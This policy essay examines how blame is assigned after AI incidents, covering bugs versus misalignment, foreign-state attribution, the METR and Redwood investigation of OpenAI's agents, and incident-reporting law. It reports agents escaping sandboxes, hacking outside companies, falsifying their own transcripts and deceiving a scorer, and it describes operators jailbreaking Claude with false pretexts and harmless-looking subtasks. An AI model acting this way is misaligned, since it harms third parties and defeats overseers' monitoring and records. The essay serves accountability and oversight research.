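If a military uses AI to help choose targets and hits the wrong one, it can blame the software. Some critics argue that the Pentagon, not its AI, should take the blame for avoidable targeting errors.

Their argument is strongest where people controlled the steps that failed. Officers decide which databases a targeting system uses, how often to update them, how long an analyst has to check each target and who approves the strike. Suppose a database still lists a building as a barracks years after it became a school. Software could process that entry correctly and recommend a strike on the school, and an analyst working from the same entry without AI might do the same. Blaming the AI would then protect the people who failed to update the database or who left too little time for checks.

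The argument is weaker if the software picked out the wrong building from accurate data. The developer would then deserve some of the blame, and so might the officials who bought the system or relied on it without enough testing. Investigators could distinguish these cases by giving the original data to analysts working without the tool, and by running the tool on corrected data. The military holds the records they would need, but it also benefits if the public blames the machine.

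### Telling a bug from an excuse

These disputes suggest four questions to ask about any explanation that blames a bug, a user or a tool.

| Question | Answer that supports the explanation | Answer that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the behaviour recur after the fix? | It stops and does not return. | It returns when the supposed cause is absent. |
| Does it appear in other harnesses? | It appears only in the faulty one. | It appears in several, including in unrelated work. |
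| Does it vary with the model? | Different models do much the same thing. | Some models do it far more than others. |
| Did the explainer have something to lose? | The explanation is costly to the organisation giving it. | The explanation protects its product or its staff. |

AISI's tests come close to answering the question about recurrence for Anthropic. The internet connection in those tests was deliberate, not a configuration error, yet Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). So although the accidental connection was a cause of Anthropic's incidents, it can't be the only reason Mythos 5 attacks outsiders. Vague instructions remain a possible cause, because AISI hadn't spelled out what was off limits either.

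Anthropic also built simulated tasks in ordinary software engineering, data work and server management that no model could finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to do so in about 59 percent of runs, which suggests that the behaviour was not limited to hacking exercises. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models on this test, but its own chart shows a higher rate, 70 percent, for the older Sonnet 4.6. The rate for the newer Mythos 5.1 was zero.

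The clearest comparison between models came from a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight production models Anthropic tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards did so in 38 percent of runs. All of them ran in the same harness, so a fault in the harness can't explain the difference.

Differences between models can mislead, though. Anthropic's newer models also behaved better than Mythos 5 in a replica of its own incidents, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness that they were being tested. If the models behaved well because they noticed the test, the improvement might disappear in a real incident. The harm they did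 in the replica may also be a poor guide to real incidents, because whenever they did serious harm, they had first written, correctly this time, that their surroundings were fake.

An explainer's interests mainly indicate how much checking the explanation needs. Anthropic's July explanation protected its models' reputation, but the company had disclosed the incidents voluntarily, and neither of the two victims it had reached by then had noticed anything. The September findings deserve more trust in one respect, because it was embarrassing for Anthropic to admit that it chose the worse version of Mythos 5. But the findings also partly served its interests, because it wants AI companies to slow down together and cited the incidents in support of that.

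### When it really is a bug

Lemieux and Abouzeid mention an Anthropic employee's agent that started several helper agents with outdated instructions that let them bypass permission checks. One of the helpers deleted other jobs, probably by accident. Replacing the old instructions would be a sensible fix whatever the helper was trying to do. Most software failures are like this, so it is reasonable for engineers to suspect a bug first. They can also act on a bug quickly. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it first saw signs that models had reached the internet, long before it understood why they had behaved that way.

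Anthropic's fourth incident, which the company missed in its first search, is a harder case. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort because the task was now impossible, but an error in Anthropic's harness stopped the abort command from working. It tried to abort seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine, collected passwords and read somebody's personal information.

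A working abort command would probably have prevented this. When researchers gave the internal research model a way to quit without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its own target. The broken command therefore explains well why the Opus 4.6 version kept going, but less well why it attacked a stranger when it could have done nothing until the session ran out.

Sometimes a bug causes misalignment. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a weighting error at Anthropic that caused an early version of a model to train on misbehaviour. The team restarted the training. If it had missed the error and the model had later caused damage, both "bug" and "misalignment" would have been correct labels, because the bug in training would have produced a misaligned model.

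## What would follow if a foreign adversary were blamed?

A foreign state can come up in debate about an AI incident in four ways. It can operate the model that does the damage, sabotage someone else's model, or steal a model that later causes harm. It can also be a rival that would gain if the incident slowed AI development at home. People can make this last claim even when no foreigner took part, because it is about how to respond to the incident rather than what caused it.

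| Role of the foreign state | What an accuser has to show | What would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Who controlled the agents, and that the state directed those people | The prompts came from somebody with no link to the state. |
| Saboteur | That somebody altered the model's data, weights or instructions, and that this changed its behaviour | An unaltered copy behaves the same way. |
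| Thief | That the model came from a stolen or copied one, and that the theft made the harm possible | A freely available model could have done the same damage. |
| Rival | That a slowdown would put the rival ahead, and that this would be worse than the risks of carrying on | The rival restricts its own AI, or keeps up mainly by copying. |

An accuser who proves part of a claim can easily assume the rest. Tracing an attack to a city doesn't show that the government there ordered it, and finding poisoned training data doesn't show that the poison affected the model. A model's own developer could also sabotage it. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, which are hidden flaws that somebody can exploit later. But to blame an incident on a backdoor, investigators would have to find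 it and show that somebody used it.

### How states attribute cyberattacks

Governments have decades of practice with the first claim because they often have to work out who hacked them. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides this work into three layers. On the tactical layer, technical staff find out how the intruder got in. On the operational layer, analysts combine those findings with information such as the political situation and form competing hypotheses about the attacker. On the strategic layer, leaders probe the hypotheses and decide who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from one layer to the next, since a log can show which flaw an intruder used but rarely shows a motive.

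Good attributions therefore draw on evidence from outside the hacked computers. In 1998, US officials discovered a series of thefts from the Defense Department, NASA and other organizations. They linked the thefts to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after they added evidence from intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings. In 2014, a researcher at CrowdStrike started from a hacker's online nickname, found the hacker's real name and photo albums, and matched office photos in the albums to the headquarters of a Chinese military unit in Shanghai.

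Rid and Buchanan also warn that investigators may find the culprit they expect. In their invented example, Saudi officials trace an attack to local Shia activists and are tempted to assume that Iran gave the orders, although the evidence doesn't show it.

AI agents weaken several of the clues investigators rely on. The last column of this table is an inference, and skilled attackers could already fake some of these clues without AI.

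| Clue | How investigators have used it | Why an AI agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | US prosecutors matched hackers' activity to office hours in Shanghai, including the lunch break. | Agents can work all night. |
| Language | Spanish slang in a spying program called Careto suggested native speakers. | A model can write in many languages. |
| Reused code | Shared modules linked a spying program, Duqu, to Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. | An agent can write new code for each target. |
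| Skill and resources | Few governments could have built and tested Stuxnet. | An agent gives expertise to people who lack it. |
| Mistakes | A leader of the hacking group Anonymous once logged in without hiding his internet address. | An agent's mistakes may identify the model but not its operator. |

An attacker's skill may become an especially poor guide to whether a government was responsible. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports an attack in which an AI system directed somebody towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed only because the utility had changed its default passwords. An investigator who assumed that anyone attacking such a network must have a government's resources could now be badly wrong.

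Some traces of the people behind an attack survive, because somebody has to choose the targets and pay for the computing, and may want to approve the riskier steps. If the attacker uses a commercial model, the provider may also have the prompts and account details, which can be better evidence than anything on the victim's machines. No provider has those records if the attacker runs a downloaded model.

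### Anthropic's espionage case

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows an AI provider using its own records to accuse a foreign state. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days, it mapped the operation, banned the accounts and notified the authorities and affected organisations. It named the group GTG-1002 and described it as Chinese and state-sponsored.

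The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude also made some things up, for example claiming to have credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

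If Anthropic is right about the operators, this was misuse as well as a foreign attack. A critic could add that Anthropic was negligent, or that it had trained a model that users could too easily get to hack. Anthropic's report repeatedly says the operators "manipulated" Claude, which puts most of the blame on people outside the company.

The report gives no grounds for its accusation against China. It doesn't list any servers, account details or working hours that pointed there, and most of the tools it describes were publicly available. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold evidence, because publishing it could have helped the group hide next time. But Rid and Buchanan argue that releasing more detail makes an accusation more credible and improves attribution and defence. The times at which people approved each step would have been useful, because people's working hours can suggest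 where they are, even if their agents run at all hours.

Outside researchers also doubted how independently Claude had worked. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do what nobody else could. That doubt is much weaker now that newer agents have broken into Hugging Face, in July, with no human directing them. However, that break-in is not evidence about whether GTG-1002 worked for China.

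### The accusations of 2026

In 2026 the US government repeatedly accused Chinese companies of theft through distillation, which is training a model on large numbers of another model's answers. AI companies had already made similar complaints. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

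On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* quotes the memo's warning that distillation lets these entities "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that a House committee had advanced a bill the day before to publicly list the entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

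The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency followed with a joint advisory on 8 September. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the advisory accused six Chinese firms. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) names four of them: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them, because a government can know that its companies are breaking a foreign competitor's terms of use and tolerate it without having ordered it.

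China's foreign ministry told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry argued that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and threatened to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Beijing had already accused US companies in July of training their models on Chinese examples, after Washington threatened sanctions over copying, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026).

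These accusations concern distillation, which doesn't itself cause the kind of damage that would start a framing contest, such as a crash of a hospital's computers. But if a Chinese model caused serious harm, US officials could use the accusations to describe that model as a stolen American one without its safeguards. They would still have to show that the copying contributed to the harm. Kratsios himself said that copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, and a developer can also leave safeguards out of a model it built without copying anybody.

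### How an accusation becomes an emergency

An accusation against a foreign state can justify unusual powers if enough people accept it. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, is the main early statement of securitization theory, which describes this process. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains the theory's parts.

The process starts when a securitizing actor, usually somebody with authority such as a minister, declares that something faces an urgent threat to its existence. The thing under threat, called the referent object, is often the state, but it can also be an industry, a national identity or an ecosystem. The declaration is only a "securitizing move" until a relevant audience accepts it. That audience may be the public or a smaller group, such as political or military leaders. Once it agrees, the actor can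 take emergency measures outside the normal rules, such as using force or suspending civil rights.

The theory is about how people come to treat something as a threat, not about how dangerous it is. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorism does, but governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war.

*WMD, WMD, WMD*, a critical reading of the 1998 book, finds it ambiguous about how declaring a threat works. Buzan and colleagues treat the declaration as an act that changes things just by being spoken, like a wedding vow, but they also say it must convince an audience, which is more like ordinary persuasion. The second version fits an AI incident better, because Congress and the public may well not believe what officials tell them.

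Suppose the president responds to the hypothetical hospital incident, in which an agent deleted six weeks of appointments, by announcing that a foreign state has attacked the country's hospitals and that the nation's survival is at stake. The president is the securitizing actor, the nation is the referent object, and Congress and the public are the audience. If the audience accepts the claim, the government might classify the agent's logs, ban foreign models and excuse domestic developers from safety rules so they can work faster.

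The only evidence that the foreign state was involved would be a server that its intelligence service once used. The evidence for the other explanations would be as good as before, but harder to discuss. Anyone who asked why the hospital had switched off its backup alarm, or why the agent had evaded an approval rule, might seem to be making excuses for an enemy.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that strategic competition between the United States and China has already made audiences receptive to such claims. Its examples of successful securitization include export controls on computer chips and visa limits on Chinese AI researchers. If this is right, the foreign-adversary explanation starts with an advantage over misalignment. Safety researchers who warn that AI could end human civilisation are also making a securitizing move, in which humanity is what needs protecting. But they have to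 persuade people that the threat exists, while an official who blames China can rely on a fear many people already have.

### Five days without a culprit

Between Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July and OpenAI's on 21 July, an official looking for a foreign attacker could have made a plausible case that one was responsible. The intruders were skilled and had taken credentials and internal data. According to Hugging Face, they worked from many short-lived sandboxes and kept moving their control system between public services.

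The timing was suggestive too. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, notes that Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a powerful open model, the week before, adding to worries in Washington about Chinese progress. The security company Sysdig had also just documented what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, so real criminals seemed to be using agents. None of this was evidence against China, but such background can make people too confident in a guess.

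Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, assumed people were behind the attack. He told Forlini that his staff had probably caught it "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". After OpenAI came forward, he said Hugging Face had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated. Someone who expected a foreign attack could have taken the same sophistication as a sign that a state was responsible.

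Hugging Face accused nobody, but if a senior official had blamed China that week, open models might have been affected first. Axios reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was already weighing a ban on them. A ban could have hurt Hugging Face itself, which was analysing the attack with GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It had tried commercial models first, but their safeguards blocked the malicious code it needed to examine. Sherman uses this case, in which a Chinese model helped defend an American company against an American model, to argue against judging models by their country of origin.

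China might also have retaliated, as it threatened to do in September over a much milder accusation. Edwards (2017) uses game theory to study when a victim should blame a suspected attacker, when it should tolerate an attack, and when "a mischievous third party or an accident can undermine peace" between states. OpenAI's runaway test would have been an accident of this kind.

A hasty accusation could even have made it take longer to find the real source. If intelligence agencies had taken over the case and classified the evidence, OpenAI and Hugging Face might not have spoken so freely about the stolen credentials that linked their investigations. OpenAI would also have had to contradict its own government publicly, when staying silent would have been easier. This is speculation, but the two companies did solve the case within days through ordinary cooperation.

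Waiting is also risky, because a hostile state could have used the time to cover its tracks or attack somebody else. But Hugging Face did not need to know who the attacker was to repair the flaws, replace stolen credentials, warn its users and call in law enforcement, and it had done all of this by 16 July.

### Racing, or securing the labs

That week, David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, responded to the trouble that Hugging Face had with American models by calling for fewer limits on them. "We're only making ourselves less competitive," he wrote. His argument was about competition with China, so it didn't depend on who had carried out the attack.

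The argument for racing is that advanced AI will give the leading country a large advantage and that China will not slow down if the United States does, so safeguards that take time would give China the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how widely officials and companies have adopted this reasoning. It quotes a statement from a hearing that the way to beat China is "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". It finds a similar emphasis on national security in major AI companies' advice to the government for its AI Action Plan.

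Much would depend on what China did. At a September Senate hearing on rogue agents, Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." She also wanted stronger safeguards. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China, which severely restricts the internet, would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy.

Gallego's view has some support in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares how the United States, the European Union and China treat AI as a security matter. According to the paper, China sees AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and responds with comprehensive state regulation. China therefore has its own reasons to control AI agents. But it could regulate the agents its companies sell and still push ahead with its most advanced research, so Ernst may also be right.

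If the accusations of copying are right and Chinese companies can extract valuable abilities from American models by asking them questions, racing to build better models also gives those companies better models to copy. How long a lead lasted would depend partly on how well American developers guarded their systems.

Better security at AI companies directly addresses the first three foreign-state claims. Vetting account holders makes it harder for a hostile state to operate a company's model. Controlling who can change training data makes sabotage harder, and guarding the weights and watching for mass querying of the model make theft harder. Some security measures also help when no foreign adversary is involved. For example, a test network with no route to the internet contains AI agents and is harder for a spy to enter.

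Rivals have made less progress toward agreements so far. Chan reports that AI governance was expected to come up at talks between Trump and Xi Jinping planned for late September, and that China's foreign ministry called for more cooperation in the same statement that rejected the US accusations. An agreement would need a way to detect cheating. Distillation is a discouraging precedent, because the US agencies believe it had been going on since at least late 2024, and the two governments don't agree that it is wrong.

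The US government has tended to treat China as a rival to beat. Export controls and visa limits are already in place, and officials have threatened sanctions, while inspections and shared safety standards remain proposals. Lab security has some official support, since Kratsios promised in his memo to share information with AI companies and coordinate their defences.

Concern for national security has also slowed American developers at least once. In June, Forlini reports, the administration used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after hearing that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards against hacking. It also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about the model's safeguards.

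Evidence from the incidents favours securing the labs over speeding up development. Faster development would not have stopped GTG-1002 from deceiving Claude or kept OpenAI's agents inside their sandbox. The best counterargument is that defenders need capable AI too, as Hugging Face discovered. But Hugging Face needed access to existing models, and OpenAI provided versions with fewer restrictions after the break-in.

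People who want stronger lab security may be tempted to stress the danger from China to win support. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a long American tradition of persuading through fear, which often worked. President Truman got money to rebuild Europe by stressing the communist threat. The same fear helped Senator Joseph McCarthy rise, and his supporters later attacked members of Truman's administration.

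Fear of China could harm AI safety by increasing secrecy. A company protecting its models from spies has good reason to keep details of its systems private, and a government that treats those models as strategic assets may classify information about their failures. The transcripts from the next break-in might then be secret, even though they could show whether a foreign operator had directed the agents or the agents had acted on their own.

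## Who holds the evidence, and what can outsiders check?

After the July break-in, Hugging Face had logs of what the intruders did on its machines, and OpenAI had nearly everything else. A victim usually sees only the part of an attack that reaches it. The developer has the model and its training records. If it was running the agents itself, it also has their instructions and reasoning. Outsiders who want to check a developer's explanation therefore often need the developer's permission to see the evidence.

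### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Usual holder | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action logs | Whoever runs the agent, and its cloud suppliers | Which commands ran, when, and from which account | Why the agent ran them |
| Reasoning text | The developer | Plans, doubts and awareness of rules | Whether the written reasons were the real ones |
| Training records | The developer | Which behaviour earned rewards | That a past reward caused a particular act |
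| Model weights | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | How often the behaviour recurs when conditions change | What drove the model on the day |
| Internal messages | The company's staff and managers | Who knew about a danger, and who decided to carry on | What the model was pursuing |
| Victims' own records | The victim | What the intruder did to the victim, and the damage | Who was running the agent, or why it attacked |

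Outsiders can check some explanations much more easily than others. They can often confirm a bug, because the supplier of the faulty software can try to reproduce it, as JFrog did with the flaws in its Artifactory server. Misalignment is harder to confirm, because the developer usually holds all the reasoning text, training records and weights. Proving negligence depends heavily on internal messages, which a company has little reason to publish.

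Victims' records are valuable because the developer didn't write them. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face's own investigation had already found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside storage account that the agents were using. The two companies had separately recorded the same traces, which is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents were the intruders. But Fortune noted that OpenAI contributed to the 23-page report that Hugging Face published in late July, which probably made the report more complete but less useful as a check on OpenAI.

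Evidence can also disappear while staff handle an emergency. After the outage in early July, OpenAI replaced the Artifactory server with a new one, which cleared the agents' first message board. The company wrote that it had preserved the old server's storage, so the messages may survive, but the outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch. After 19 July, staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew the agents had taken over. These steps were sensible because the agents controlled a research cluster, but an investigator would want a copy of each machine before anyone wiped it.

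### What OpenAI let METR and Redwood see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of METR and Redwood Research, have come closer to the full record than any other outsiders. OpenAI agreed to their investigation on 29 July and set its limits. The investigators could answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to their behaviour.

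OpenAI asked for the last question. The question was reasonable, because many of the tasks were impossible, but it also gave OpenAI a chance to share the blame with the test's designers.

Wijk and colleagues could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. The period they investigated excluded the warnings in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July. It included 27 June, when staff let the test continue despite an alert, but none of the seven questions was about what staff knew or decided. Their investigation could therefore produce good evidence about misalignment but little about negligence.

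The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and asked for more. OpenAI gave them about 200 more, and late on the last day it added a full copy of the agents' main message board. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, they tested how complete their evidence was. In a random sample of 100 messages from the board, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but only three of the agents that had written those 15 appeared in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 percent of the relevant activity. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and that search had missed most of the activity.

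OpenAI then invited the team back for 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for every agent that used the main board. With these, the investigators could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the action that produced them, and probably identify the source of another six. They had now spent six days on site and had about 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

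The extra evidence changed their findings. On the third visit, they learned that agents had succeeded in falsifying entries in their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained such entries. The ones they found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would be harder to notice, so the true figure could be higher. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public report would probably have been based on less than a third of the activity and would not have mentioned the falsified records.

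The message board might have been altered too. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran the server, and OpenAI made its copy of the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think tampering is unlikely but could not rule it out. They saw agents try to delete messages but never saw an attempt succeed.

### A suspect as research assistant

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Three people could not have read them all in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to the model. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

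Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of it was wrong. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and it once invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

One mistake looked more like sympathy. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of Sol to review the case, it wrote that the first copy might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

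Wijk and colleagues found no case of Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed one. A model from another company might have been less likely to excuse the agents, though it could have made ordinary mistakes just as often. Using one would also have required OpenAI to let a competitor's system read its transcripts. Checking a random sample by hand would also have helped. The investigators did some of this, but found both the transcripts and Sol's reports hard to interpret.

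The outside reviewers had to rely on OpenAI's word for several facts. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI assured them that nobody had removed anything from the transcripts, and that they were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. They noticed no sign of missing text, but had no independent way to check whether critical steps were missing.

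They also could not run the research model that drove most of the attack. OpenAI had encrypted it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. That was a reasonable precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would do the same again.

### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in a private version of the report. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures, such as the number of agents it had launched, and some background on how it had trained and used the research model. It commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and sent its last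 edits two days before publication.

There were some protections. The investigators were free to describe the terms of their access, and they marked many of the places where OpenAI had removed something. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. Readers have to trust the investigators about this, rather than OpenAI.

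The investigators acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a hostile report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent" and argue that companies should not be punished for sharing information voluntarily. They say OpenAI was forthcoming and gave them broader data when they asked for it.

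Critics reply that OpenAI got credit for an independent investigation while controlling its scope and its text. OpenAI could also decide not to invite the same people next time. Some critics want access to be compulsory after a serious incident, as it is for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The NTSB can subpoena evidence and publishes its own conclusions. It relies on manufacturers' engineers to help establish the facts, but they take no part in its analysis.

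OpenAI's edits don't seem to have dictated the report's findings, since Wijk and colleagues disagreed with the company about the agents' main motive and described many embarrassing details. The limits on scope probably did more to protect OpenAI, because they excluded questions about its managers.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. OpenAI gave METR some access but allowed neither of these for the research model. If access were compulsory, investigators would no longer depend on the companies' goodwill, but a government would still need investigators with the skill to use that access, and many of them would come from the small group of people who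 now work with the companies.

### California's subpoenas

Other outsiders had asked for more information from the start. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding details of the hack. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it a month later, but the company decided what to include. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence.

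Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It alleges that those messages described only some incidents, and only in general terms. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents the company knows of.

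This is one side's account. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment, but the article, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, includes no reply. Companies commonly object that a subpoena is too broad or covers confidential legal advice, and OpenAI may have done so here. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that CrowdStrike and other experts were assisting its lawyers, an arrangement that could help it keep some of their work confidential. None of this determines whether a court would force OpenAI to hand over more.

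According to the state, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office during the inquiry that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. METR had documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major developers. The two counts may be based on different definitions, and a loss of control could be anything from a few minutes of unapproved internet access to an attack on another company. Still, the gap suggests that outsiders' lists leave out many incidents.

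The complaint also shows why internal messages matter. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert on 19 July came first. Timestamped messages between OpenAI's responders could show which account is more accurate, and how much staff already knew from the warnings in May and June.

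### What the law makes companies report and keep

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same kinds of incident | 72 hours |
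| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" involving a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | "Without undue delay" |

Under SB 53, developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. A report must give the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether the incident involved a model the company was using internally. The law doesn't require the developer to attach logs or explain the cause. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so a victim could not use that law to find out what a developer told officials.

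It is debatable whether SB 53 required the Hugging Face break-in to be reported. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The clause on deceiving a developer doesn't require injury, but it requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so that exclusion may not apply. But the agents were mostly trying to deceive an automated scorer, and a lawyer could argue that this isn't the same as deceiving OpenAI.

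New York's shorter deadline would get information to officials sooner, but the explanations in these early reports would often be guesses. Anthropic took a week to publish its first explanation of its own incidents and another six weeks to revise it. Lawmakers who want a reliable explanation would need to require a second report later.

The EU has gone further. Its AI Act requires developers to document serious incidents as well as report them. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI has, also agree to analyze the root cause and keep their incident records for at least five years. The European Commission can also demand documents and access to a model, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. These powers resemble what critics of the METR arrangement want.

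But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the July attack, so it could argue that the exemption applies. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The Act's definition of a serious incident is also narrow. It covers events such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property, and it's unclear whether the theft of code and credentials would qualify.

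None of these laws clearly requires a developer to save the transcripts, server copies and model weights from a failed test. SB 53 has a five-year retention rule, but it covers information a company has redacted from its published safety documents. US companies generally have to preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but by then staff may already have wiped a machine or let a log expire.

The EU Act contains a useful model for a broader rule. If a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring, causes a serious incident, its provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. Such a rule, applied rigidly, could have delayed OpenAI's staff in July while agents were still attacking. A rule that let staff disconnect a machine at once, but required them to copy it before wiping it, would avoid most of that problem.

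### The US government's testers

A government testing agency could examine evidence that a company won't make public. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small Commerce Department division that assesses the safety of new AI models.

CAISSI's independence is now in doubt. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISSI officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). A month earlier, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser who accused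 Chinese entities of copying American models, and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding. The centre has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months.

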